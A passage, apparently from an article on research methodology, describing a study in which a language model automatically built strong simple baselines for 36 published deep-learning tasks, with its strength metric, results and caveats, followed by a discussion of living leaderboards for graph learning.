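Most of these remedies require extra work from authors or reviewers, and reviewers have less time for each paper. Submissions to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, rose from 11,603 in 2025 to 19,525 in 2026. In *Automatic Construction of Strong Simple Baselines*, Ellington, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model could do some of this work. They took 36 prediction tasks from studies that had introduced deep-learning methods in *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and related journals. For each task, Claude Opus 5 had to write a program that learned the task from the study's training data. The program could run for at most 30 minutes on ordinary processors and couldn't use a pretrained model.

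They scored each attempt by how much of the deep-learning method's advantage over a trivial rule it recovered:

strength = (automatic baseline − trivial rule) / (deep-learning method − trivial rule).

If always guessing the most common answer scores 50%, the published method scores 90% and the automatic baseline scores 88%, the baseline's strength is 38/40, or 95%. Across the 36 tasks, the median strength was 95.5% and the mean was 85.7%. The automatic baseline matched or beat the published method on 12 tasks.

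This check is best at catching studies that left out a simple method. More than half of the successful programs used gradient-boosted trees, a standard technique that combines many small decision trees. But 47 of the 157 successful programs used PyTorch, a toolkit for neural networks, so not all the baselines were that simple. The check doesn't establish that 12 studies made false claims, because a method can be useful for reasons other than its score, and Ellington and colleagues couldn't always reconstruct a study's task exactly.

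Some details of the experiment could have made the baselines look stronger than they were. The researchers excluded 23 of 180 attempts because they produced no usable predictions. Counting these as zero lowers the mean to 79.6% but doesn't change the median. For most tasks, the model could also read the score it had to match, though that probably made little difference. In a separate experiment on nine tasks, the median was 88% when the model had the study's full text, and 82% to 83% when it had neither the text nor the task description. With so few tasks, this gap could be due to chance.

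The automatic baselines failed on some tasks, including six with a median below 50%, all of which used raw inputs such as genetic sequences or atomic coordinates. A weak automatic baseline is therefore poor evidence that a published gain is real, though a strong one is a good reason to question the gain. An author could run an automatic baseline in an afternoon before submitting a paper. For comparisons between language models, the closest equivalent is an automatic search for the rival model's best prompt.

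A living leaderboard, which collects published results as they appear, exposes outdated scores copied from old papers. Ritzert's leaderboard for graph learning shows each paper's results beside the three best known scores for the dataset. It also adds scores for a simple graph network and a plain neural network if the paper left them out, so reviewers can quickly spot a missing or outdated baseline. Reprocessing the whole collection takes about three days on two graphics processors. The software currently needs a paper's source files, which are available for about 80% of recent papers at three leading conferences.

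The evidence that such lists work is only a correlation. The census found a lower rate of outdated scores on the Open Graph Benchmark, and also on the Long Range Graph Benchmark, a more recent group of datasets that includes Peptides-struct. A newer dataset has had less time to accumulate better scores that a paper could miss, so age may explain part of the difference. Comparing the rate on the same datasets before and after Ritzert's leaderboard opened would be a better test.
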